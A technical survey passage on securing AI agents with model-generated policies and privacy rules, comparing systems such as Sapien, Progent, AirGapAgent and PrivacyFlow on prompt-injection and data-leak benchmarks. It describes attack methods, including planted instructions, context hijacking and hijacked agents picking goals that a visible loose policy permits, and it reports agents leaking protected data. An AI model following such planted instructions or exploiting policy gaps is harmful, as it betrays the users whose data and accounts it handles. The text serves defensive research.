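Tool lists do well on AgentDojo because many of its attacks need a tool that the task doesn't. On Toolathlon, the attacks mostly use the task's own tools, and the lists block only a third of the attacks. To save money, the researchers ran the other three models on only 20 of the Toolathlon tasks, with 40 attacks. Depending on the model, Sapien blocked 62.5% to 85.0% of these attacks, and the tool lists blocked 22.5% to 35.0%.

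These comparisons don't show how much of the improvement comes from keeping track of earlier calls. The tool lists put no conditions on arguments, although Conseca and Progent both do. If a task names the file the agent should write, a condition on the path will block writes to other files without tracking earlier calls. A comparison with conditions on single calls would have separated the effect of checking arguments from the effect of tracking calls. The generator also used a second model call to correct Sapien's policies, but not the tool lists.

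With Progent, 1.0% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, while Sapien left around 5 to 7% of attacks unblocked. These figures don't show that Progent is safer, because the agent in its test resisted most attacks even without a defence, whereas Sapien's test assumes that an agent without a policy would carry out every attack.

### Tasks lost and time added

Without an attack, the agent completed one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks under Sapien than with no policy. On the full Toolathlon set, its success rate was within 4% of the unrestricted agent's. On the 20-task subset, it completed 43 of 80 runs across the four models with Sapien and 45 without a policy.

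The losses mostly arose because the generator had to predict what the data would look like. One policy required the hotel name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the database had "London Luxury". In another task, the user wanted to change a standing order for rent that the bank had stored as a single payment, and the model behind `verify_with_ai` rejected the change. Some policies also left out a reading tool that the agent needed.

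How easily the agent recovers from a refusal depends on which call was refused. On Toolathlon, it got past 84% of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, refusals were rare (54 in 388 runs), but the agent followed only 17 of them with a permitted call. Most of these refusals blocked the change the user had asked for, such as a new payment amount, and there was no other way to make it.

On Toolathlon, Sapien also lost fewer tasks than the tool lists, even though its policies are stricter. A generator that can only allow or forbid `send_email` for the whole task may forbid it to be safe. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to carry out an emailed TODO list, and the tool list excluded sending email because of the risk of leaks. The task failed because the TODO list required a reply. Sapien deferred that part of the policy and then permitted an email only to the sender.

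Most of the extra time goes into writing the policy. With Gemini 3.8 Flash on Toolathlon, writing it took 148 seconds per task on average, and a whole task took 679 seconds instead of 548. The delay matters more for short tasks. On AgentDojo, the average task took 66 to 144 seconds under Sapien, depending on the model, and 12 to 62 seconds with no policy.

### The attacks that remain

On the full Toolathlon set, Sapien did not block 75 of the 212 attacks, although the test assumed a faithful generator, meaning one that nobody has tampered with. A faithful generator can still write a looser policy than necessary. Tiffany and colleagues attribute 16% of the 75, or 12 attacks, to policies that were looser than Sapien's language required. Some of these policies limited file writes to a folder when they could have named the file.

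The other 63 were what they call semantic attacks. In most of these, the harm is in the content the agent produces. In one task, the user asks for a walking route across a campus, and the attacker wants it to pass through dangerous construction zones. In another, the user asks for a summary of interview feedback, and the attacker wants it to present a rejected candidate as a strong hire. The agent has to write to the file in either case, and it uses the same tool and path for the harmful text as for the correct text. The remaining semantic attacks come through sources to which the user delegated the task.

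By this count, a generator that made the best possible use of Sapien's language would have blocked at most 149 of the 212 attacks, or 70%. The boundary between the two groups may not be that firm, because on the 20-task subset Claude Opus 5's policies blocked 34 of 40 attacks and Gemini 3.8 Flash's blocked 27, a larger gap than one would expect if so few failures were due to imprecise policies. Better models might therefore help more than the 70% figure suggests.

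On AgentDojo, semantic attacks make up 82.1% of the unblocked cases and imprecise policies only 1.8%. The remaining 16.1% come from tools for reading that Sapien left unrestricted so that the agent could explore. An attacker who only wants the agent to visit a particular web address can use these tools.

In practice, attacks could succeed less often or more often than the unblocked share. The rate could be lower because a real agent may ignore a planted instruction, and a model that answers a `verify_with_ai` question may notice that a rejection has become a recommendation. It could be higher because the researchers fixed the attack goals in advance, whereas an attacker who could predict the policy would choose a goal that it permits.

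Tiffany and colleagues write that generally no policy, even in a language like Sapien's, allows only appropriate trajectories. Whether a trajectory is appropriate can depend on what a text means, and nobody has an exact test for whether an email faithfully summarises a document. The refund is unusually easy to check because a name and a number determine the right payment, and a program can compare both with the transaction history. When Alice asks for replies to her urgent mail, Sapien could limit the agent to one reply per message, addressed to the sender, but the reply to her manager could still describe Bob's operation.

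## Model-written rules for who may receive which information

Keeping Bob's operation out of the reply to Alice's manager requires a rule about which information may go to whom. In several designs, a language model supplies such rules. The model may filter data before it reaches the agent, assess each item before the agent shares it, or label documents in advance so that a fixed program can enforce the labels.

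### Giving the agent only the data a task needs

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) splits the work between two models. The first, the minimiser, receives the user's task t and all the user's data U, and selects a subset U_min that the task needs. The second model talks to the outside party, such as a restaurant or a clinic, and holds only U_min. The minimiser never receives the outside party's questions, so they can't influence what it selects.

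The design is meant to stop an attack called context hijacking, in which the outside party describes a situation that would make disclosure proper. In one test, the outside party told an agent booking a restaurant table that aliens had invaded and would attack Earth unless it revealed the user's age. An agent can't ignore all such claims about context, because medical details that are improper to share with a restaurant are proper to share with a doctor. An ordinary agent running on Gemini Ultra protected 94% of the data it should have withheld, but only 45% under attack. With the minimiser, it protected 97% under attack.

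The second model can't reveal data it never received, so an attacker can extract at most U_min, the data the minimiser passes on. The minimiser may not choose the right data for the task, and Bagdasarian and colleagues accept that current language models lack formal guarantees. If a doctor reasonably asks for something outside U_min, the agent must ask the user for permission.

The data in this test consisted of 26 separate fields, such as medications and pet ownership. Alice's mailbox would be harder to minimise, because a program can drop a field more easily than part of a message like Bob's. The design also assumes that U is trustworthy, but a mailbox contains a lot of text from strangers, which could include instructions aimed at the minimiser.

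*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes AgentSandbox, a framework that adds more layers of protection around a minimiser. A persistent agent keeps the user's profile and has no direct contact with outside services. For each task, it starts a temporary agent, which receives only what the minimiser releases and is discarded afterwards. A filter checks the temporary agent's results before the persistent agent receives them, and a firewall with fixed rules checks all messages to and from outside services.

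After each round of tasks, a component of AgentSandbox scores the outcomes for usefulness and privacy and revises the data-sharing policy to improve the score. The policy is a prompt, so a model has to interpret it every time, and no program can check a disclosure against it the way Conseca's enforcer checks a tool call.

Zhang and colleagues tested the framework on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. With the framework, 4.34% of attacks succeeded on average, and without an attack the agent completed 82.00% of tasks, compared with 83.81% for an agent with no defence. They report that 58.84% of attacks succeeded against the undefended agent, but their results for the four groups of tasks average about 44%. AgentDojo only tests for planted instructions, so an agent that told the manager about Bob's operation in an honest reply would pass.

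### Judging each item before sharing it

Lan and colleagues instead leave all the data with the agent and try to improve its judgement. They prompt the model to describe the task and its context, then classify each personal detail as necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate to share, and only then write its answer. On PrivacyLens, this prompt alone reduced the share of responses that leaked something from 30.4% to 23.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 37.3% to 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

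Training with the keyword reward described earlier had a larger effect on some smaller models. On held-out examples, the share of answers that contained every required item and no restricted one rose from 24.5% to 73.4% for Mistral 7B, but only from 37.5% to 50.0% for Qwen2.5 14B.

The reward looks for exact keywords, so an answer that revealed Bob's operation in other words would receive no penalty. The trained models also improved on PrivacyLens, which uses a model to detect leaks, and this suggests that they learned more than to avoid certain words. However, Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* reports substantially higher risks when static privacy benchmarks are turned into dynamic environments.

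The designer also has to decide how much weight to give withholding restricted information relative to including required information, because workplace norms don't specify it. When Lan and colleagues gave required keywords a quarter of the weight of restricted ones, Qwen2.5 7B withheld all restricted information in 82.8% of answers and included all required information in 68.8%. With the weights reversed, both figures were 71.9%.

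### Labels for a fixed gate

A model that evaluates each disclosure separately can reach different decisions about the same disclosure. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) examines an obvious remedy, in which a model labels each document once and a deterministic program enforces the labels.

Their setting is a clinic whose staff and patients ask an assistant questions about stored documents. A gate, which is a reference monitor for retrieval, checks every document before the assistant receives it. Two fields of a document's label affect the decision. One is its sensitivity tier, such as "financial" or "clinical, sensitive", and the other is the list of roles that may receive it. The clinic also records which people each requester is responsible for. For a requester r and a document d, the rule is:

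permit(r, d) = valid(r) ∧ role(r) ∈ roles(d) ∧ (open(d) ∨ subject(d) ∈ assigned(r))

Here valid(r) means that the requester's role applies in the setting where they use it, and open(d) means that the document's tier is public or internal. A nurse can therefore read a lab report if its list includes nurses and the patient is one of hers. The wording of the request isn't an input, so persuasive phrasing can't change the decision.

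Thornton and colleagues wrote labels by hand for 105 synthetic documents and had each of 24 fictional people request every document, which gives 2,520 decisions. The gate made the expected decision every time, permitting 259 requests and refusing 2,261. This confirms that the program works, but not that the policy is good. It also means that if the labels are changed, any wrong decision must come from the new labels.

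The researchers then replaced the hand-written labels with model-generated ones. The model received each document's title, type, subject and full text, and definitions of the tiers and roles. It also received guidance, for example that financial records go to billing staff and mental-health records only to doctors. The researchers tested six models, one of them both with and without extended thinking.

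| Configuration | Tier matched | Role list matched | Wrongly released | Wrongly refused | Changed across five labellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78% | 55% | 40 | 31 | 115 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no thinking | 83% | 57% | 44 | 27 | 108 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 52% | 64 | 34 | 96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 30% | 39 | 28 | 124 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 23% | 9 | 100 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83% | 80% | 11 | 26 | 28 |
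| GPT-5.4-nano | 82% | 69% | 16 | 36 | 13 |

The percentages are shares of the 105 documents, and the other columns are counts out of 2,520 decisions. All columns except the last describe the first labelling.

The models were fairly good at describing what a document contained and much worse at listing who should receive it. When the researchers restored the hand-written fields one at a time, they traced every violation to the list of roles. They argue that the document doesn't contain the information needed to decide who may receive it. An insurance form may contain a diagnosis and a billing code, but it doesn't show whether the clinic lets nurses read such forms.

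For the same reason, the low match rates are weaker evidence about the models' ability than they might seem. A new records clerk with the same guidance might also get many of the lists wrong. A single annotator wrote the labels by hand, and Thornton and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate model error from human disagreement. Fuller guidance would probably raise the scores, but then a person would have written more of the policy.

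A second test used court rulings as the correct answers. The same models judged 214 disclosures from HIPAA cases directly, without a gate. GPT-5.4-mini did best, matching the courts on 87.8% of the disclosures. But only 20 of the disclosures were prohibited, and it classified 11 of those as permitted.

### Five labellings of the same documents

Each configuration labelled the same documents five times from identical input. Between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 access decisions (0.5% to 4.9%) changed across runs.

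The result holds even if the hand-written labels are wrong. If each decision has one correct answer, a decision that differs between runs must be wrong in at least one of them. Claude Haiku 4.5's five labellings therefore contain at least 124 errors in total, or about 25 per labelling on average. This minimum excludes any errors that all five runs share.

A clinic that labels its documents once would keep whichever policy that run produced. In five runs, Claude Opus 4.8 with thinking turned off wrongly released 44, 52, 32, 21 and 23 documents, as judged by the hand-written policy. The clinic would have no sign of whether it had kept the policy with 52 wrong releases or the one with 21, because the gate enforces either one consistently. Relabelling at every request would make the variation visible, but a nurse might then get a record on Monday and be refused the same record on Tuesday.

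Less variation doesn't necessarily mean fewer improper disclosures. GPT-5.4-nano changed only 13 decisions, but 9 of them concerned documents the hand-written policy withholds. GPT-5.4 changed 40, all concerning documents the requester was entitled to see. The researchers turned off random sampling for the OpenAI models where they could, but some variation remained. The Anthropic models ran at their default settings, so the table isn't a fair comparison of the two companies' models.

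A majority vote over the five runs helped little. For Claude Opus 4.8, it gave 33 wrongful releases, compared with 34 to 57 in single runs. For Claude Sonnet 5, it gave 66, more than any single run, because voting preserves an error that most runs share. Thornton and colleagues suggest that a model should draft the descriptive fields and an accountable person should approve the list of roles, but they haven't tested this yet.

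### Model-written contracts as an answer key

Guo and colleagues use model-written rules to score agents, not to restrain them. GPT-5.4 writes what they call contextual integrity contracts for the tasks in their benchmark, AgentCIScope. A contract here is a list of constraints for a particular task, not a statement of what a component guarantees. It names the people involved, the applications, the information the agent may use, and the protected items. Each protected item has a subject, a type, an exact value and the people who must not receive it. In the hiring example, the protected item is a note about a misdemeanour from 2017, while the agent may freely use the candidate's interview stage and references.

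A contract has to pass four checks:

- every protected item belongs to a fixed list of 39 types;
- the three privacy personas described earlier, each queried three times, agree that the disclosure is inappropriate;
- a model, given the text of the relevant privacy law, confirms that the law prohibits the disclosure;
- the permitted information is enough to complete the task and doesn't conflict with the protected items.

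This produced 212 contracts, which the researchers turned into 936 tasks with 2,771 protected items. The agents never received the contracts. Their instructions didn't ask for protected information, but a model had reworded the instructions to encourage oversharing, for instance by asking for the source's exact wording. The researchers kept only tasks in which an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol leaked something. The leakage rates given earlier therefore describe deliberately difficult tasks, and the rate in ordinary office work could be much lower.

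Agents with similar completion rates leaked at very different rates. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 99.0% of the tasks and leaked in 94.4%, while Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code completed 97.1% and leaked in 32.5%. Claude Opus 5 leaked more often, in 43.6% of tasks, when it ran in OpenClaw, another agent framework. Claude Sonnet 5 leaked in 49.4% of tasks on the first run, but over five runs it leaked at least once in 68.7% of tasks.

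These figures depend on the contracts, which a model also wrote. If a contract protects something that people would willingly share, the benchmark counts a reasonable disclosure as a leak. People therefore need to validate such contracts before they can serve as ground truth. In a sample of 50 tasks, human annotators agreed with 94.3% of 157 protected items and 99.4% of 180 permitted ones. Each task has about three protected items, so the 5.7% disagreement on those items could affect up to 17% of tasks.

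The annotator had reasons for the disagreements. For example, the annotator thought hotel staff could properly learn some of a guest's preferences because this would help them serve the guest. Agents also leaked personal preferences more than any other type of information, at 84.7% on average, compared with 17.1% for credit-card details. Some of that gap may reflect disagreement about which preferences agents may share, rather than failure by the agents.

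GPT-5.4 also judged whether each agent had leaked anything, and it matched human judgement on 92.0% of the sampled tasks. In *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026), two judging models gave the same verdict on 99.8% of scenarios. But this kind of agreement mostly concerns whether a fact reached someone, and two judges working from the same mistaken rule will agree on the wrong verdict.

### Why the scores don't share a scale

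The studies count different things as failures, and their reference answers come from different places.

| Study | Source of the reference answers | What counts as a failure | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasarian and colleagues | a model, following a stated privacy preference | revealing a private field | yes |
| Lan and colleagues, own test | GPT-4 | including any restricted keyword | no |
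| Thornton and colleagues, clinic | one human annotator | a wrong decision for one person and one document | no |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-5.4, with a human check of 50 tasks | any protected item reaching a prohibited recipient | no, but tempting instructions |

An agent that protects two items and leaks a third fails the task in AgentCIScope, but it would score 67% on AirGapAgent's measure. Of the clinic's 2,520 decisions, 1,620 were easy refusals in which the requester's role belonged to a different part of the organisation, so an error rate over all the decisions looks small. Apart from the court cases that Thornton and colleagues used, these tests relied on synthetic data. None measured whether a generated rule matched what people in a real office wanted.

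### Evidence that models' judgement is improving

*PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for relying on a model. Its system makes an agent plan its disclosures before it acts. The model traces where each piece of data came from and why, and simulates what the recipient could infer by combining it with what they already know. The system then shares a reduced version, blocks the disclosure or asks the user. The simulation could in principle catch indirect hints such as "Bob can't lift anything until March".

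The PrivacyFlow evaluation used 986 sequences of about six office tasks each. Without PrivacyFlow, agents running on six models avoided violations in 68.1% to 89.5% of individual tasks, but in only 13.0% to 52.9% of whole sequences. Six independent tasks at 89.5% each would all succeed about 51% of the time, so this drop is roughly what one would expect. PrivacyFlow raised the share of sequences without a detected violation by 22 to 55 percentage points. A simple instruction to protect privacy changed the rate for individual tasks by at most 3.2 points.

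The same models did much better when the system made them reason in steps, so they can apparently apply privacy norms better than they do by default. AgentCIScope supports the same conclusion, because leakage varied widely among the agents tested and those that leaked least completed nearly as many tasks as the others. Increasing model size alone is a less reliable way to improve results, since GPT-5.4 matched fewer of the clinic's role lists than its two smaller versions did.

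PrivacyFlow's reference answers are also model-written, and Staab and colleagues made every task solvable without an improper disclosure, so the benchmark leaves out cases like Alice's request to explain why Bob is away, where the task requires one. Their main test also had no attacker. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) constructs attacks that misrepresent an information flow so that the agent violates a norm. For example, even a model with excellent judgement would send Bob's details to a stranger if it believed an email that falsely identified the stranger as his doctor.

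PrivacyFlow can ask the user when it is uncertain. This let agents complete more authorised tasks, but it also returned decisions to the person who had delegated the work.

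## Why a generated policy carries no precise contract

MiniScope, Conseca and Progent each contain a part with an exact guarantee, for example that no call runs outside the current policy. Their failures come from the parts around it: a plan that includes a needless deletion, a recipient pattern that accepts `eve@work.community`, or a first policy that allows payments to anyone. Many of these are probably ordinary mistakes that better models will make less often. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Mihai Christodorescu, Earlence Fernandes, Ashish Hooda, Somesh Jha and ten co-authors, May 2026, since revised) argues that policy generators lack more than accuracy. They have no contract, because nobody has stated precisely which policy a generator ought to write for a given task.

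### The argument in steps

1. A reference monitor can enforce a policy exactly, because it only has to compare each call with written rules.
2. Its guarantee is conditional on the policy. The monitor keeps the agent within the rules, but this doesn't establish that the rules match what the user wanted.
3. To remove the condition, someone would have to prove that the generator always writes the right policy. The proof would need a formal specification of which calls to allow and which to deny after every possible history of calls and results.
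4. No such specification exists for tasks that arrive in ordinary language.
5. A proof about the generator therefore has no statement to establish.

A little notation shows where the difficulty lies. Let h be a history, and let A(P, h) be the set of calls that policy P permits after h. The monitor's contract is:

for every P, h and c: if the monitor runs call c after h, then c ∈ A(P, h)

Every term here has a definition, so a programmer can check the monitor's code against it. If G(t) is the policy that the generator writes for task t, its contract would have to look like this:

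for every t and h: A(G(t), h) = S(t, h)

S(t, h) is the set of calls the agent should be allowed to make in task t after history h. The left side is still clear, but S is undefined. The phrase "the calls that satisfy least privilege and contextual integrity" doesn't define it, because neither principle determines a single set of calls for a request like Alice's.

It would also be very hard to prove anything about a model with billions of parameters, but even if engineers could verify language models, they would still need S. And if they had S as a program for every task, they could give it to the monitor directly and would not need the generator.

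Randomness alone doesn't rule out a precise contract. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that classical trusted components are predictable either because they are deterministic or because cryptography bounds their chance of failure. MiniScope relies on such a bound. An agent could in principle guess a user's access credential, but Zhu and colleagues treat the probability as negligible, given the security of the authentication protocol. Nobody can derive an error rate for a policy generator from an assumption of this kind. Researchers can only measure one on sample tasks, which requires reference answers.

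Telling the model which principle to follow doesn't solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks the generator to "adhere to the principle of least privilege", and point out that this is itself an instruction in ordinary language. Nothing guarantees that the model will interpret it correctly or follow it consistently. Even a model that always followed the instruction would have to interpret it. For the comment on GitLab issue 745, the model could grant two browser permissions or one API permission, and the instruction doesn't favour either.

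### A component that does have a specification

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) describes a policy engine for agents that run shell commands. The engine first runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system and records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. It translates these calls into abstract actions, such as copying or uploading, and keeps the command's effects only if the policy allows them.

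In one example, a company wants an agent to read the inventory file `servers.csv` but never send it to an outside site. Someone labels this file "Sensitive", and every other file starts as "Public". The rule allows an upload only if the file's label is "Public". A copy gets the original's label.

| Command | Label of `report.txt` beforehand | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Upload `report.txt` | Public | allow |
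| Copy `servers.csv` over `report.txt` | Public | allow, and relabel `report.txt` as Sensitive |
| Upload `report.txt` | Sensitive | deny |

In this system, a file is "sensitive" exactly when it carries that label. Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, so they can prove statements about every possible run. They proved, for example, that a denied action leaves the recorded security state unchanged. Users can also state their own requirements, such as no network access after the agent reads a sensitive file, and prove that the policy satisfies them.

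The proofs depend on two things they don't cover. One is the translation from system calls to abstract actions, which Sistla and colleagues call the semantic contract. System calls don't show exactly how data moved inside a program, so the engine makes conservative assumptions. For example, if a script reads one file and then writes another, the engine assumes that data passed from the first to the second.

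The other is the set of initial labels, which has no similar safety margin. An old copy of the inventory in a folder that nobody labelled starts as Public, so the agent may upload it, and every theorem still holds. Sistla and colleagues used a single policy for all their tasks and changed only these labels, so a person still decides which files matter. A policy generator would have to infer this from a sentence.

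### Three gaps between a request and a policy

The phrase "no precise contract" covers three problems that would need different remedies.

One reason a generated policy carries no precise contract is that neither least privilege nor contextual integrity has a formal definition for the task. MiniScope can define a minimum because it starts from a finished plan and a fixed hierarchy of scopes. Alice's request contains neither, and her office has no written list of norms. If two security experts each wrote a policy for her request, one might allow replies to clients while the other confined the agent to colleagues. Each could defend the choice as least privilege, and no calculation would show which was wrong.

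The generator is also probabilistic, so the same input can produce different rules, as happened with the clinic's document labels. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to building memory protection on a hardware bit that only sometimes prevents data from running as code. Making the model deterministic would remove the variation, but the model could still make the same mistake every time, and there would still be no bound on how often it is wrong.

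The remaining problem is that a policy language has terms for functions, addresses, amounts and text patterns, while people give instructions such as "do not share sensitive data" or "do not take harmful actions". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that the meanings of "sensitive" and "harmful" depend on context and that formal policy languages cannot express them. If Alice asked her agent to keep anything sensitive about colleagues out of its replies, a generator could forbid the word "operation". That rule would block a message about the operation of a new server but allow one saying Bob was having surgery.

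The set of possible actions may not be fixed either. A phone's operating system has a known list of permissions, but an agent can combine tools as it runs and visit any web address. Tiffany and colleagues contrast a payment tool, whose effect is clear from the recipient and the amount, with a tool that runs any Python program the agent supplies. The Python tool's only argument is the program's source code, so applying a rule to it would require working out what the program does.

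### Mutual entailment

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that letting the model interpret the instructions at run time is the wrong choice for security. It proposes automatically translating them into formal policies whose correctness someone can verify, and criticises existing systems for typically leaving this translation to a model call that nobody validates.

The correctness criterion that it suggests is mutual entailment. The instruction and the policy must agree on every authorisation decision in every state that the system can reach. If T is the text of the instruction and P is the policy, then:

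for every reachable state s and call c: T authorises c in s ⟺ P permits c in s

The criterion rules out over-permission and under-permission alike, and the policy that Conseca's paper prints for Alice fails it on both counts.

Nobody can check this criterion directly, because its left side has no mechanical test. Suppose a client writes, "It would help to have this today." Whether Alice's request authorises a reply depends on whether the message is urgent, and careful readers might disagree about that. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that any automatic procedure for judging entailment is itself probabilistic. A second language model used to compare T with P also lacks a contract.

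Solvers like Progent's don't solve this problem. They can't compare a formula with a sentence until someone translates the sentence into a formula, and that translation is what needs checking. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that leading models produce well-formed temporal logic from ordinary language more than 90% of the time, but that the formulas often fail to capture the intended property, so verifying a system against them gives false assurance.

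The proposal therefore relaxes mutual entailment in three respects, each of which is an open research problem.

Grounding means agreeing in advance on a set of named concepts and what they refer to. Alice's company might define a colleague as anyone in the staff directory, and sensitive material as anything from the personnel department. It then makes sense to ask whether T and P agree under those definitions. *ActGov* (2026) takes a step in this direction by having a model draft policies only over a finite set of records. But the definitions still have to be supplied, and they can be wrong. Bob told Alice about his operation in an ordinary email, so it wouldn't count as sensitive under the company's definition.

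Checkability concerns how reliable the comparison can become if T and P are restricted to certain forms. Alice could fill in a template, such as "reply to unread mail from my team", by choosing each part from a menu. A program could then translate her choices by fixed rules. But she could no longer ask for anything the template's author hadn't foreseen, and being able to do that was the reason for using a language model. Any useful restriction must therefore fall between the template and free text.

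Synthesis requires a translator that comes with a bound on how far P can diverge from T and can refine P as the task develops. A useful bound would have to cover the worst case, or at least give more weight to harmful disagreements, because an attacker will try to steer the agent towards the decisions on which P and T disagree. A guarantee that they disagree on at most 1% of decisions in ordinary use would therefore be weak evidence of security. Measuring any disagreement also requires knowing what T authorises, so synthesis depends on progress with grounding.

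### Defining security through oracles

Another approach is to write the specification first and leave its hard parts as named placeholders. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) does this with oracle functions, imaginary functions that always return the right answer, whether or not anyone could build them.

| Oracle | What it returns |
|---|---|
| H_p | the objective that the user's prompt expresses |
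| H_Tr | 1 if the trajectory so far serves that objective, otherwise 0 |
| H_a | 1 if the proposed action serves it, otherwise 0 |
| I | the inputs that acted as instructions for the action |
| L | the sources of a given input |

The framework defines four properties with these functions. Task alignment requires an allowed objective and a trajectory that serves it. Action alignment requires each action to serve it. Source authorization concerns who gave the instructions behind an action, and data isolation concerns where its data may go. An action a is secure in its context if all four hold:

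```
secure(a) ⟺  o ∈ O and H_Tr(trajectory, o) = 1          (task alignment)
         and H_a(a, trajectory, o) = 1                   (action alignment)
         and for every source s of an instruction behind a:
             s is authenticated or H_a(a, trajectory, o) = 1

(source authorization)
         and for every source s and destination d of the data in a:
             (s, d) ∈ R                                  (data isolation)
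```

Here o is the objective that H_p extracts from the prompt, O is the set of allowed objectives, and R is a list of permitted flows.

This has the form of the missing specification, since S(t, h) could be the set of actions for which the formula is true. Its content depends on the oracles, above all on H_a. In one example, a cooking assistant suggests recipes and searches the user's medical records for dietary restrictions. Siu and colleagues set H_a to 0 because suggesting recipes doesn't require medical data. Yet they define H_a as 1 if an action contributes to the objective, and a user with a severe allergy might think that the search contributes. The notation doesn't specify whether an action must be necessary or merely useful, a distinction on which least privilege depends.

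Even with perfect oracles, the formula's condition for source authorization excludes nothing. Action alignment already requires H_a to be 1, and whenever H_a is 1 the source authorization condition is automatically true. In another of the paper's examples, a recipe website contains an instruction to pay with a particular card, and the assistant obeys. Siu and colleagues count this as a violation even though the purchase serves the task, because only the user should choose the card. Their combined formula allows it anyway, because the exception they added so that an agent could follow a recipe when asked to also applies to the website's payment instruction.

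If the list R allows information from Bob to reach the manager, the reply about his operation is allowed, but if it doesn't, the agent can't mention that he will be away. A finer list could treat Bob's health as a separate source, but someone has to write that entry and recognise the information when it appears in an email.

Siu and colleagues compare the oracles to ideal functionalities in cryptography, which describe what a perfect component would do. Cryptographers can often prove that a real protocol is as good as the ideal one, but real agents have only approximations of the oracles, such as a language model acting as judge. They acknowledge that how good an approximation must be to give a practical guarantee is an open question, and that identifying which inputs caused an action is an unsolved problem in the study of how models work internally.

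Harm can also come from a combination of steps. An agent might copy a sensitive file into a repository and later open that repository to every user of the machine. Each step may serve the task, but together they expose the file. Siu and colleagues mapped documented attacks from 87 papers onto their four properties, but say they can't prove the four are sufficient.

### Sapien's "invariant"

Sapien's central assumption is that the generated policy reflects user intent. Tiffany and colleagues call this the policy integrity "invariant" (the quotation marks are theirs) and describe it as informal. In programming, an invariant is normally a condition that holds at every step, and one can often prove it from the code. Nobody can prove this one, because no part of the system contains the user's intent in a form that a program could compare with the policy.

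The design secures part of the invariant by isolating the generator from hostile input. Tiffany and colleagues write that the invariant then "only requires" the model to translate the user's intent accurately. However, the generator has no contract guaranteeing that its translation will be accurate.

The word "intent" also has two meanings here. Elsewhere in the paper, Tiffany and colleagues explain that Sapien doesn't judge whether a request accurately states what the user was thinking. If a user names the wrong file for deletion, Sapien has no reason to refuse. In practice, the invariant concerns the content of the request. This limit is reasonable, but it leaves open what a vague request such as "handle my inbox" means.

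Tiffany and colleagues also respond to the objection that constraining one language model with another is circular. They argue that the generator is isolated and has a narrower job than the agent. It translates one request and stops, so it has little opportunity to drift from its goal or improvise over many steps. This is a good reason to expect fewer errors from the generator, but we can't infer from it how many fewer.

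### An invented example of error rates

Suppose a generator writes an acceptable policy for 95% of tasks, and a user gives it 200 tasks over a few months. These numbers are invented, and "acceptable" assumes a judge whom everyone trusts. On average, 200 × 0.05 = 10 of the policies will be bad. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 200 are acceptable is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500.

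| Share of acceptable policies | Average number of bad policies in 200 tasks | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 0.0035% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |

A user who wants a 99% chance of getting through 200 tasks without a bad policy would need a generator that errs on about one task in 20,000.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If a generator mishandles replies to people outside the company, it will probably do so every time. In the extreme case, there is a 5% chance that all 200 policies are bad and a 95% chance that none are. The average number of bad policies is still ten, but the chance of having none is much higher than with independent errors. Correlated errors are therefore better for most users, but they are also easier for an attacker to find, since anyone with access to the same model can try common requests and see which ones produce loose policies.

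Some bad policies only block a legitimate call, and most loose policies are never attacked. Continuing with invented numbers, suppose that six of the ten bad policies allow a harmful action. Suppose also that the agent reads a planted instruction asking for that action in one task out of twenty, and obeys it half the time. The user can then expect 6 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.15 successful attacks over the 200 tasks. Most users would never notice a problem, but a service with 10,000 such users would have about 1,500 successful attacks.

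### Whether isolation protects against attackers

Tiffany and colleagues claim that an attacker has no channel for subverting policy generation. If this is right, the generator is unlike the monitor that is correct 99% of the time, because the user's own requests determine when it fails and an attacker can't feed it inputs that make it fail.

However, an attacker can exploit a policy that is too loose without predicting what it will wrongly allow. Sapien adds the policy, its Python functions and the generator's reasoning to the agent's context so that the agent can plan calls the enforcer will accept. A hijacked agent can therefore also see which harmful calls the policy allows. A planted instruction can give the agent several goals and tell it to pursue whichever one the policy permits.

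Two of the policies in Sapien's tests were too loose even without tampering. One specified which scheduled payment the agent could edit but left the new recipient open. Another misnamed a parameter, which left the real parameter unrestricted. An attacker can even benefit from a policy that faithfully follows an ambiguous request, such as "reply to Bob" when the inbox contains messages from two people called Bob, one of whom is the attacker.

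The claim that no channel exists also depends on the deployment. Zhu and colleagues trust a user's high-level instructions but not the full text of the prompt, because people paste in material from elsewhere. If someone pasted a customer's message and asked the agent to summarise it for the team, Sapien's generator would read that message as part of the request. Tool documentation could be another route when outsiders write the tools, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that agents now take instructions from external tool descriptions and add-ons. A deployment that used only its own tools and kept pasted text apart from the request would come much closer to having no channel.

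### Whether people do any better

A human expert can't prove that a policy matches someone's intent either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* itself lists administrators who make policies too permissive among the ways people undermine security. A model may even write better policies than an expert. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) reports that on a medical benchmark, its generated policies covered substantially more of the written requirements than earlier hand-coded rules.

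This objection is largely right, and it shows which gaps are specific to language models. Any policy writer would struggle with the missing definition of least privilege for a task and with words like "sensitive", because these problems come from translating intent into rules. Replacing the model with a person, or with a far better model, would change how accurate the guess at S is but wouldn't define S.

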